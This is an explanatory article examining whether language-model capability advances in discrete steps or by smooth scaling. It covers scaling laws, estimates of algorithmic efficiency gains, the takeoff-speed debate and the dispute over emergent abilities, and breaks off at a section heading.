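# Does language-model capability grow in compounding steps or by smooth scaling?

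## What would count as a step, and what would count as smooth progress?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner recalled in *Situational Awareness: I. From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024) that in 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 could barely count to five without a mistake. In November 2026 the software developer Simon Willison reported in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that the newest Claude model could build any software a user could imagine and clearly describe.

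Some people describe progress in language models as a series of steps, each building on the one before: larger models, then prompts that got models to reason in writing, then training in reasoning, then agents that use tools. Others describe continuous improvement driven by more computing power and a steady supply of better methods, in which no single invention matters much for long. The two accounts are harder to tell apart than they sound, partly because "step" and "compounding" each have several meanings, and partly because progress that looks smooth on one graph can look jagged on another.

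### Building and using a language model

Training has two phases, and the first, pretraining, usually takes longest. The model predicts the next word throughout an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make later predictions more accurate. Given "The capital of France is", an untrained model spreads probability across its whole vocabulary, while a pretrained one gives most of it to "Paris". Meta pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate.

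Post-training is all the training after that, and it shapes how the model answers, reasons or acts. AI companies moved a growing share of their training budgets into it during 2024, according to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*. Much post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning from human ratings of answers turned a raw text predictor into the helpful chatbot released as ChatGPT.

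Both phases use compute, meaning arithmetic operations on specialised chips. Training GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ operations. A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. Under a simple scaling law, error might fall by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute.

People then use the model by prompting it, which means typing text for it to continue or answer. The wording of the prompt affects the response. If a user adds "Let's think step by step" to a question about 17 × 24, the model may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before it answers 408. Those written intermediate steps are a chain of thought. Developers train a reasoning model, largely by reinforcement learning, to produce long chains of thought without being asked. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, is an early example. Longer chains use more test-time compute, which is computation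 done while answering. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before its answer uses roughly a hundred times as much as one that writes 100. Another way to use more test-time compute is to sample many answers and keep the most common one.

A model on its own only outputs text. To run a program or search the web, it needs a scaffold (many developers say "harness"), which is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. A coding scaffold, for instance, runs the model's code, feeds any error message back as text, and lets the model try again. The model and its scaffold together form an agent.

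Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On MATH, a well-known set of high-school competition problems, the best models solved about 5% in 2021, around half by mid-2022 and over 90% by 2024. Such scores stop being informative near 100%, so researchers have built measures with no ceiling. One is a capability index, a single score estimated from a model's results on many benchmarks. Researchers can use it to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if the two share few tests. Another is a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

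The benefit of a new method can also be measured as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match it. Aschenbrenner put the gain from chain of thought at more than tenfold on mathematics and reasoning problems. He also cited a finding that people liked the answers of a small model trained on human ratings about as well as those of a model more than a hundred times larger without that training. This finding measures raters' preferences, so it doesn't establish a hundredfold gain in the ability to solve problems. Any compute-equivalent gain can be misread in this way if its benchmark isn't given.

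### Level jumps, slope changes and new inputs

Suppose a capability index has been rising by 10 points a year, and a new method adds 5 points at once. This is a level jump, a one-off rise above the earlier trend. If progress then continues at the old rate, the field stays six months ahead of where it would have been. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate, say from 10 points a year to 15.

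| Time since the new method | Old trend | Level jump of 5 points | Slope change to 15 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 105 | 100 |
| 6 months | 105 | 110 | 107.5 |
| 1 year | 110 | 115 | 115 |
| 2 years | 120 | 125 | 130 |

The two columns have the same score after a year, so the gap over the old trend at that point is not enough to tell which change has happened, even though the forecasts diverge from then on. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a LessWrong essay on the longer-run debate, counts both a sudden step in capability and a sudden step in how fast capability changes as discontinuities.

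Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, publishes a capability index that may show such a slope change. The top scores on the index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and the rate was roughly constant before and after that. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the writer nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speedup came from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. An industry-wide curve can therefore bend because one company changed its methods and took the lead.

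A step can also be a method that opens up a new kind of input, which developers can then buy more of. Such a step is easy to miss on a chart. Test-time compute is the obvious example. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that models could make good use of only hundreds of tokens of thinking, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, and that millions of tokens would correspond to months. That leaves room to grow by about four factors of ten. To convert this into training compute, he used a 2021 result on the board game Hex, where about 16 times more compute during play could replace about 10 times more in training. If language models followed the same rule, which was a guess in 2024, four factors of ten at test time would match roughly three in training.

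A new input of this sort can look like either of the other two. The index climbs steeply while spending on the input rises from almost nothing. Once that spending is a large share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does, and the index may return to its old rate of growth. An observer midway through would report a slope change, but ten years later the same episode might look like a large, gradual level jump.

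Two cautions apply to every claimed step. First, the old trend already includes gains from new methods. If a method worth 5 points arrived every six months and nothing else improved, scores would rise 10 points a year entirely through steps, and the next 5-point method would only continue the trend. Second, models are released at intervals, so scores rise in jumps even when progress is on trend. With a new model every six months on that same trend, each release would add 5 points, and a real level jump of 5 points would appear as one release that added 10.

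### Progress against compute and progress against the calendar

Most arguments about smoothness omit whether progress is measured against compute or time. By the Epoch AI estimates that Aschenbrenner used, training compute rose about a hundredfold from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-3 in 2020, and then by another factor of 30 to 100 up to GPT-4 in 2023. If every tenfold increase produced the same improvement, the three models would lie on a straight line when plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale. But progress per year would have been three or four times faster in the first year than in the next three, even with no change in method. According to Aschenbrenner, the first year was faster because GPT-3 filled an existing datacenter, whereas each later model needed a new and larger one.

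Capability can also follow a straight line when plotted against time but show repeated jumps when plotted against pretraining compute. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, compared versions of GPT-4 on its own set of agent tasks. OpenAI's post-training raised performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the whole move from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. On a graph against pretraining compute, that gain is a vertical line because the base model is the same. The graph against time can still stay straight if such gains turn up regularly and some of them come just as growth in compute slows.

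Scott Alexander thinks the field advances roughly this way, through distinct steps that together form a smooth curve. His Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists landmark discoveries, including the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and test-time compute in 2024. He argues that new paradigms have let scaling continue after older approaches stopped converting scale into results efficiently. He would therefore forecast by extending the current trend, even if continuing it requires an invention nobody has made yet.

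### What "compounding" can mean

In the literal sense, gains compound when they multiply. If two methods each have a compute-equivalent gain of 3 and work independently, a model that uses both performs as if it had 9 times the compute. If they fix the same mistakes, the combined gain is smaller, perhaps 4. Aschenbrenner multiplied gains in his forecast. He estimated that raw compute and the efficiency of training methods each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3.2 times, so what he called effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

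Gains that multiply do not necessarily bend a capability curve upward. On an index where each tenfold gain in effective compute adds 10 points, a method that triples effective compute adds a little under 5 points, and a second such method adds a little under 5 more. Gains that compound at a steady rate therefore form a straight line over time on this index, so someone who believes in smooth scaling can also accept that gains compound.

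Compounding can also mean that later methods need earlier ones. *Prompting, Scaffolding, Post-Training* traces such a lineage in the history of reasoning methods. Prompts first drew out intermediate steps from models that had not been trained to produce them. Scaffolds then sampled many chains of reasoning and chose among them, or let the model alternate between reasoning and acting. Post-training later taught models to manage some of this themselves. A method called STaR illustrates the dependence. A model writes out reasoning for many problems, and developers train it on the reasoning that reached correct answers. A model that never reached a correct answer would give them almost nothing to train on. The order was not strict, however, since WebGPT had a language model looking things up on the web before the scaffolds that interleaved reasoning with action. A method may also need all its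 predecessors and still add very little capability.

The kind of compounding that matters most for long-run forecasts is AI speeding up AI research. It is the only kind in which progress speeds up further progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander starts from a coding assistant that does 1% of the work of creating a new AI and asks what happens as the share rises to 5%, 50% and 100%. The speedup grows much faster late in that range. If AI does its share instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, a 1% share makes research roughly 1% faster, a 50% share makes it twice as fast, and a 90% share makes it ten times as fast. People disagree about whether this compounding has started. The futurist Naam (2026) put the sceptic's side in September in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*

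### Who holds which view

The best-known term for the stepwise account is Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling", which means "fixing obvious ways in which models are hobbled by default". These fixes include chain of thought, scaffolds, tools and training on human feedback. He expected them to bring "step-changes in usefulness", with chatbots giving way to agents that work like remote colleagues. The same essay is also one of the most emphatic statements of the smooth account. It says that forecasting models able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027 "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". The two claims are compatible because the straight lines describe effective compute and the step-changes describe what people can use the models for, so citing the essay for only one account leaves out half of its argument.

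Shunyu Yao, who helped create the ReAct method for combining reasoning with action, made a clearer case that advances depend on earlier ones in *The Second Half* (2025). Yao wrote that "RL finally works", meaning that reinforcement learning (RL) "finally generalizes", so that one recipe now serves a wide range of tasks. The ingredients are language pretraining on a huge scale, growth in data and compute, and the idea of reasoning and acting. Yao argues that reinforcement learning had existed for decades but became general only once the other ingredients were in place. Yao is claiming that accumulated prerequisites produced a qualitative change, but does not report a measured jump on any index.

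OpenAI's version is the tidiest and the weakest as evidence. In July 2024 the company showed its staff five levels of progress, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Reasoners would solve problems at human level, agents would take actions, and innovators would aid invention. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected, in *Misnaming and Other Issues with OpenAI's Human Level*, that "levels" implies a known order, and that plenty of people act competently without being able to solve problems at doctoral level. The objection is fair. Even if the order proved right, the scheme doesn't measure how fast capability grows, and smooth progress would also pass through the levels in sequence.

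Willison's inflection points, which come from daily use, raise the same difficulty. He names three in twelve months. With Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, his coding agent was right by default for the first time. Models from June 2026 onwards could solve a problem by brute force, given a goal and suitable tools. By September and October, the newest models had become good at 3D modelling and at making fun games. Before the first of these points, he had avoided relying on a coding agent because he had to correct it too often. Even if error rates fall steadily, there is a month when using the agent becomes quicker than working alone, and to the user that month feels like a step. Willison could not decide whether the latest Claude model was a fourth inflection point or "just another incremental improvement".

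On the smooth side, scaling-law researchers point to how regularly error falls as compute grows. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a broader argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first, and he expected it to have nearly the same effects. His test for smooth progress is whether world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, which he expected it to do. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so progress could be smooth in Christiano's sense and still bring change faster than any living person has seen.

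In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, responded line by line to Christiano's essay. He accepted that the precursors existed but denied that they settle anything. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, contained little new technology, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. The first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it went critical, but at that point it was of no practical use to anyone. Christiano's essay had anticipated part of this objection. It argued that progress is smooth along whatever dimension people are working to improve but can jump along others, and that usefulness should rise steadily because AI developers work on it. That is a good reason to expect smooth progress on the benchmarks that companies compete over, but a weaker reason to expect it on abilities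 nobody was aiming at.

### What would count against each view

In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander summarises Yudkowsky's reply that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once someone knows which metric to graph, even if it didn't look gradual at the time. Defenders of smooth progress can hardly be proved wrong if they pick the metric afterwards, nor can defenders of steps if they count every impressive release as one. The observations below are therefore useful only if the measure, the horizontal axis and the size of the expected departure are fixed beforehand.

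A claimed level jump fails if models that use the new method fall on the line drawn through earlier models. A claimed slope change fails if the lead over the old line stops widening. Testing this takes time because the faster trend in the table above is only 2.5 points ahead after six months, a gap that ordinary scatter between models could easily hide. The claim that a method opened a new input to scale fails if adding more of that input soon stops helping. If reinforcement learning produced equally general models without large-scale language pretraining, that would count against the dependence claimed in Yao's recipe.

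A lasting departure from trend across several benchmarks and several companies would count strongly against the smooth account if neither growth in compute nor the usual supply of new methods could explain it. A long plateau while compute kept rising would count against it just as strongly. Christiano's economic version fails if output doubles in one year without first doubling over a four-year period.

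The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has come close to running such a test. He had seen reasonable arguments that progress in 2025 could be very fast, and that greatly expanded reinforcement learning might bring models to an eight-hour time horizon by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that the expansion had happened, along with several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but that no very large jump had followed. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and around 210 days over the longer record. This is evidence against a big jump in level during those months, but it doesn't rule out a change in slope.

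## What do scaling laws predict, and where do new methods fit in?

The smooth account draws most of its support from scaling laws, which predict loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. To calculate loss, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token in a test passage, then average the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% on the correct token.

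### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Loss fell along a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were plentiful:

- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions
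- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens
- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is the training compute, in units of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations

L is the loss. The large constants depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. The exponents matter more because they set how steeply the loss falls. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, an 11% fall from any starting point. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude in compute. A fortyfold change in the network's ratio of width to depth had only a slight effect on the loss.

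Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted one formula to the results of more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on finite data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so total compute is C ≈ 6ND. For any compute budget, some split between model size and data gives the lowest loss.

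With a budget of 10²³ operations, the best split under this formula is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The two penalties are then 0.14 and 0.17, and the loss is 2.00. With ten times the budget, the best split is about 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, the penalties fall to 0.10 and 0.12, and the loss is 1.91. The extra compute removes 30% of the avoidable loss but less than 5% of the total loss. Another tenfold increase would remove 30% of the remaining avoidable loss, only 0.07.

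The two teams disagreed mostly about how to split a larger compute budget between model size and data. For a tenfold budget, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both by the same factor. Hoffmann's team tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla performed clearly better. Hoffmann's team attributed part of the earlier error to Kaplan's team using one learning-rate schedule for training runs of every length, and part to most of the models in that study being small.

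Both formulas are out of date, though developers still use their general form. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes Hoffmann's confidence intervals and puts the floor closer to 1.8. The well-known rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which came from the other two estimation methods Hoffmann's team used, doesn't match the fitted constants, which imply about 75 in the example above. The rule also minimises loss only for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers now train them on far more text than the rule recommends, up to 100 times as much according to Patel and Han (2026) in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. Neither formula covers post-training, and Hoffmann's team fitted networks that use all their parameters for each token, whereas many current models are mixtures of experts, which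 use only some.

### What the formulas leave out

Hoffmann's formula predicts a model's loss, not its benchmark scores. It could predict that Chinchilla would have a lower loss than Gopher, but not that Chinchilla would score 67.5% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher. It also could not predict that Chinchilla would do worse than Gopher in a few subjects, such as college mathematics, where Chinchilla scored 32% and Gopher 37%. How loss could fall steadily while new abilities appear suddenly is a separate question.

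The formulas also contain no dates, so a forecaster who wants one has to assume how fast training compute will grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an Epoch AI estimate that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the tenfold increase in compute needed for the fall from 2.00 to 1.91 would take about 20 months.

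### Effective compute

Methods also improve, and forecasters usually account for this by multiplying physical compute by an efficiency factor. The product is called effective compute. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, a training run of 10²⁴ operations that uses it counts as 2 × 10²⁴, and the forecaster reads the predicted loss off the old curve. Aschenbrenner's estimate of tenfold growth a year uses effective compute, as does *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation.

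The approach has also been used outside language. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reported a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match a landmark 2012 image classifier. It also quoted Grace's older survey of fields such as chess and Go, where improvements formed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". Grace thought those estimates were probably optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems where progress is fast.

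For language models, the standard figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, data and loss on standard texts. They then replaced N in Hoffmann's formula with N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year and a is a rate to be estimated, and did the same for D. The formula therefore treats a later model as if it were larger and had more data. By their best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a 22,000-fold gain from methods. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Counted in factors of ten, a little under two-thirds of that growth came from physical compute.

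The formula assumes smooth progress, so it spreads improvements evenly over the years, whether they came steadily or in two large jumps. Ho and colleagues looked for jumps by trying versions in which the exponents changed over time. These predicted held-out models about as well as the preferred version, so the data don't show which is right. They also split the record at various years and found markedly faster progress after the split only for 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. They judged this weak evidence of any speedup. They estimated the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, nearly two years' worth of progress, with an interval from 3.3 to 46.

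They also warned that nobody had observed a 22,000-fold gain directly, and that some recent methods might help only large models.

### Taking a modern model apart

To look for the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach's team trained a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components were the function each artificial neuron applies, the encoding of word order, the rescaling of numbers between layers, the learning schedule, and the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the model in response to its errors. Most of the newer versions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

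They also compared the transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes text in order and carries forward a running summary. A transformer can access all earlier tokens directly. At this small scale, all the changes together, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7-fold. Even with published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, the total stayed under 100-fold.

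So most of the gain was missing, and the team suspected it appears only at larger scales. They trained LSTMs of up to about 20 million parameters and transformers of up to about 29 million, and subtracted a floor of 1.9 from each loss. The remaining loss fell with compute C as C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for modern transformers. On a graph with logarithmic axes, these are straight lines with different slopes. The horizontal distance between them is the compute-equivalent gain, and it grows with scale. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. A transformer with 2017-era components had an exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so the later refinements shifted the line but changed its slope little.

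The benefit of rebalancing data and parameters also grows with scale, but for a different reason. Following Kaplan's advice wasted little compute near the budgets his team had tested, but the further developers extrapolated it, the more compute they wasted on models that were too large for their data.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations:

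| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer trained on Kaplan's advice | 352× |
| Kaplan's to Hoffmann's balance of data and parameters | 3.7× |
| All the improvements with a constant gain | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. But at 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better methods might yield only about a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from hardware over the same time.

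A cautious reader might not put much weight on the figure of 352, given the team's own sensitivity test. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, even if the curves stay fixed at 10¹⁶ operations. The experiments took three days on eight older chips, and the extrapolation covers five or six orders of magnitude. Few people have tuned LSTMs for scaling, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The finding that two changes dominate is more reliable, since it held in every variation the team tried.

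A later analysis, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), suggests that they may even have understated the role of scale. They counted mixtures of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies that put it at 7-fold and 20-fold at particular compute budgets, and in both the gain rises with compute. Using an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, Forethought also calculated that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the halving time would have been about 13 months instead of 7, and nearly all of that progress would still have come from the transformer.

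The measured growth in efficiency depends heavily on the baseline. As mixture-of-experts models with the same design get larger, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold.

### How fast do methods improve?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes used these results to argue that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact. Suppose developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except the size of their models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025, Ho's method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms had not changed since the switch. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer and the right settings for it, the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018,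 or about 30% a year.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had guessed fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that double counting explains much of the difference. Suppose a company buys more chips, communication delays cut the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The engineers have made a real 1.5-fold gain, but a forecaster who already counted the new chips at 60% use should not count that gain again as better methods.

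Byrnes also applied the argument to nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. That 600-fold fall means the cost halved every nine months, which is close to Ho's rate. Byrnes's rough breakdown is 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from engineering for particular chips. These factors are guesses, and Byrnes has no experience of training language models, but they show that costs can fall quickly without a fast stream of new algorithms.

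Critics of the first version replied that leading Chinese models use dozens of techniques that Gundlach's team never tested, including an optimizer that may by itself give a twofold gain. One of Gundlach's team agreed that such techniques matter but said that most came after 2023, the last year their study covers. A critic also pointed out that Gopher matched two openly documented model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute, for no obvious algorithmic reason. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on far more books. Byrnes did raise the estimate for core algorithms from 3–5-fold to 10-fold.

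Most of the gains seem to come from data, as Beren Millidge (2025) had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Patel and Han tested this by training every combination of seven public model designs and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. With up to 10¹⁹ operations per run, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a 1.57-fold gain per year, or about 15-fold over the whole period. Patel and Han suspect that filtering helps small models most, because a large model has enough capacity to learn mediocre text as well.

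These estimates are lower than Ho's. Others are far higher:

| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the transformer | about 1.3× |
| Patel and Han | Public designs and data, scored on easy multiple-choice tests | 1.57× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text-prediction loss, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1× |
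| Ho and colleagues | Text-prediction loss across published models | about 2.7× |
| Scher | Least compute needed to match an earlier benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or nearly 60× (weighted average) |

Aaron Scher took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, found the models that each set a new low for the training compute needed to reach a given score, and drew a line through those models over time. This measures how fast others can catch up with a capability that already exists. Catching up can be much easier than extending the frontier, because developers can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by Anson Ho in February 2026, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting leaves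 out the compute used to train the larger model.

Many of Scher's trend lines are also based on only a few models. The slope ranges from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year depending on the score, and one critic said this spread proves the method unreliable. The critic had also blamed the high result on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed them, the weighted average was still 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the critic withdrew that objection. Newer models may also have been tuned more towards the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of their compute to test time, which a count of training compute misses. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

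Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, now guesses that the growth rate is about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho also accepts Parker Whitfill's serious criticism that the original method wrongly treats all developers in a given year as equally good. Correcting for this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. Errors this large undermine any forecast that needs the yearly rate to within a factor of two. Ho's higher guess also fits poorly with the history of model design. Tenfold growth a year over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, would be nearly a millionfold gain, but the two models' designs don't look that different.

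### What a scaling-law view commits its holder to

Strictly speaking, a scaling law describes how loss falls as compute grows under one training recipe. It predicts that the recipe will stay on its curve, with each tenfold increase in compute reducing loss by a smaller absolute amount. A large training run that used the same recipe but landed well off the curve would count against the law. The law does not imply that benchmark scores will rise smoothly, that progress over time will be smooth, or that no new recipes will appear.

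New methods can change a scaling curve in two ways. Some shift it sideways by a constant factor, which raises effective compute by that factor at every scale. Others make it steeper, so the gain grows with compute. The transformer seems to be of the second kind. It multiplied effective compute by perhaps 8 at small scales, and the gain grew over the following years as compute budgets increased. On a chart against time, this one invention could look like years of steady progress. Scaling laws therefore don't rule out steps, and a smooth efficiency trend is poor evidence that there weren't any.

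The usual version of effective compute makes a stronger assumption, that methods and compute are interchangeable at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes this as capability = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Its alternative, for an extreme case, is capability = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms stop helping once A exceeds T. If methods improve while training compute stays fixed, capability keeps growing under the first formula but soon stops under the second until compute increases. Recent experience doesn't clearly match either formula. Epoch AI observes that capabilities rose during the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

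Some of the most important inventions hardly appear in this accounting. Patel and Han argue that better model designs mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. A technique that prevents a run of 10²⁶ operations from failing may save no compute in a run of 10¹⁹. Its measured gain in a small experiment would then be 1, and its benefit would show up later as growth in physical compute.

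## Do abilities appear suddenly as models get larger?

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but people want language models to add up numbers, pass exams or write programs that run. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which such abilities seemed to arrive abruptly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above chance. If these jumps are real, they are steps in capability that come from scale alone, without any new method.

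### Thresholds in the 2022 record

| Task | Models at or near chance | Models clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | Smaller versions of GPT-3 | GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters (2.3 × 10²² operations) |
| MMLU, the multiple-choice exam | GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer | The largest models of each family (3–5 × 10²³ operations) |
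| Word in Context, on whether a word means the same in two sentences | GPT-3 and Chinchilla at every size | Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters (2.5 × 10²⁴ operations) |

When GPT-3 failed the last task, its developers suspected the model's design and suggested building a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded with the same kind of design as GPT-3 and about eight times the training compute.

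The threshold for an ability can vary between models, as Wei and colleagues noted. Google's LaMDA needed roughly five times as much compute as GPT-3 before it could do the same arithmetic. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. The list of emergent abilities also included some techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which helped only models trained with more than about 10²³ operations.

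### Tasks in which every step must be right

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that harsh scoring creates most of these jumps. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right and has the same independent chance of success at each. If its accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of completing the task rises from about 12% (0.90²⁰) to about 82% (0.99²⁰).

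In the table below, the error rate per step halves from each row to the next.

| Error rate per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 0.004% |
| 20% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 2 | 12% |
| 5% | 1 | 36% |
| 2.5% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 1.25% | 0.25 | 78% |

Counting wrong steps would show steady progress from row to row, while counting only perfect answers would show almost none for two rows and then a steep climb. On a test of only 100 questions, the early progress could be missed entirely, because the model in the first row would almost certainly score zero and the model in the second row would still have about a 30% chance of scoring zero.

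Schaeffer and colleagues derived the same effect from a scaling law. They let the loss per token be L = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. The probability of one correct token is then e^(−L), and the probability of k correct tokens in a row is about e^(−kL). With longer answers, accuracy climbs at larger model sizes. They concede that errors are not independent, but the formula roughly reproduces the published curves.

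They then tested it on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to the public, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Their ability seemed to appear suddenly when only perfect answers counted, but the same answers improved steadily with model size when scored by the number of wrong digits. When the researchers added more test questions, even the smallest model gave perfect answers more often than chance. The choice of models also matters, because the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and a gap that wide makes almost any rising curve look abrupt.

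The same team examined BIG-Bench and found possible emergence under at most 5 of its 39 scoring rules. More than 92% of the claimed cases appeared under one of two rules, exact match with the target answer or all-or-nothing marking of multiple-choice questions. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two rules. More convincingly, the team deliberately produced sudden "abilities" in image models where nobody had reported any, by scoring the models harshly.

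### Jumps that survive gentler scoring

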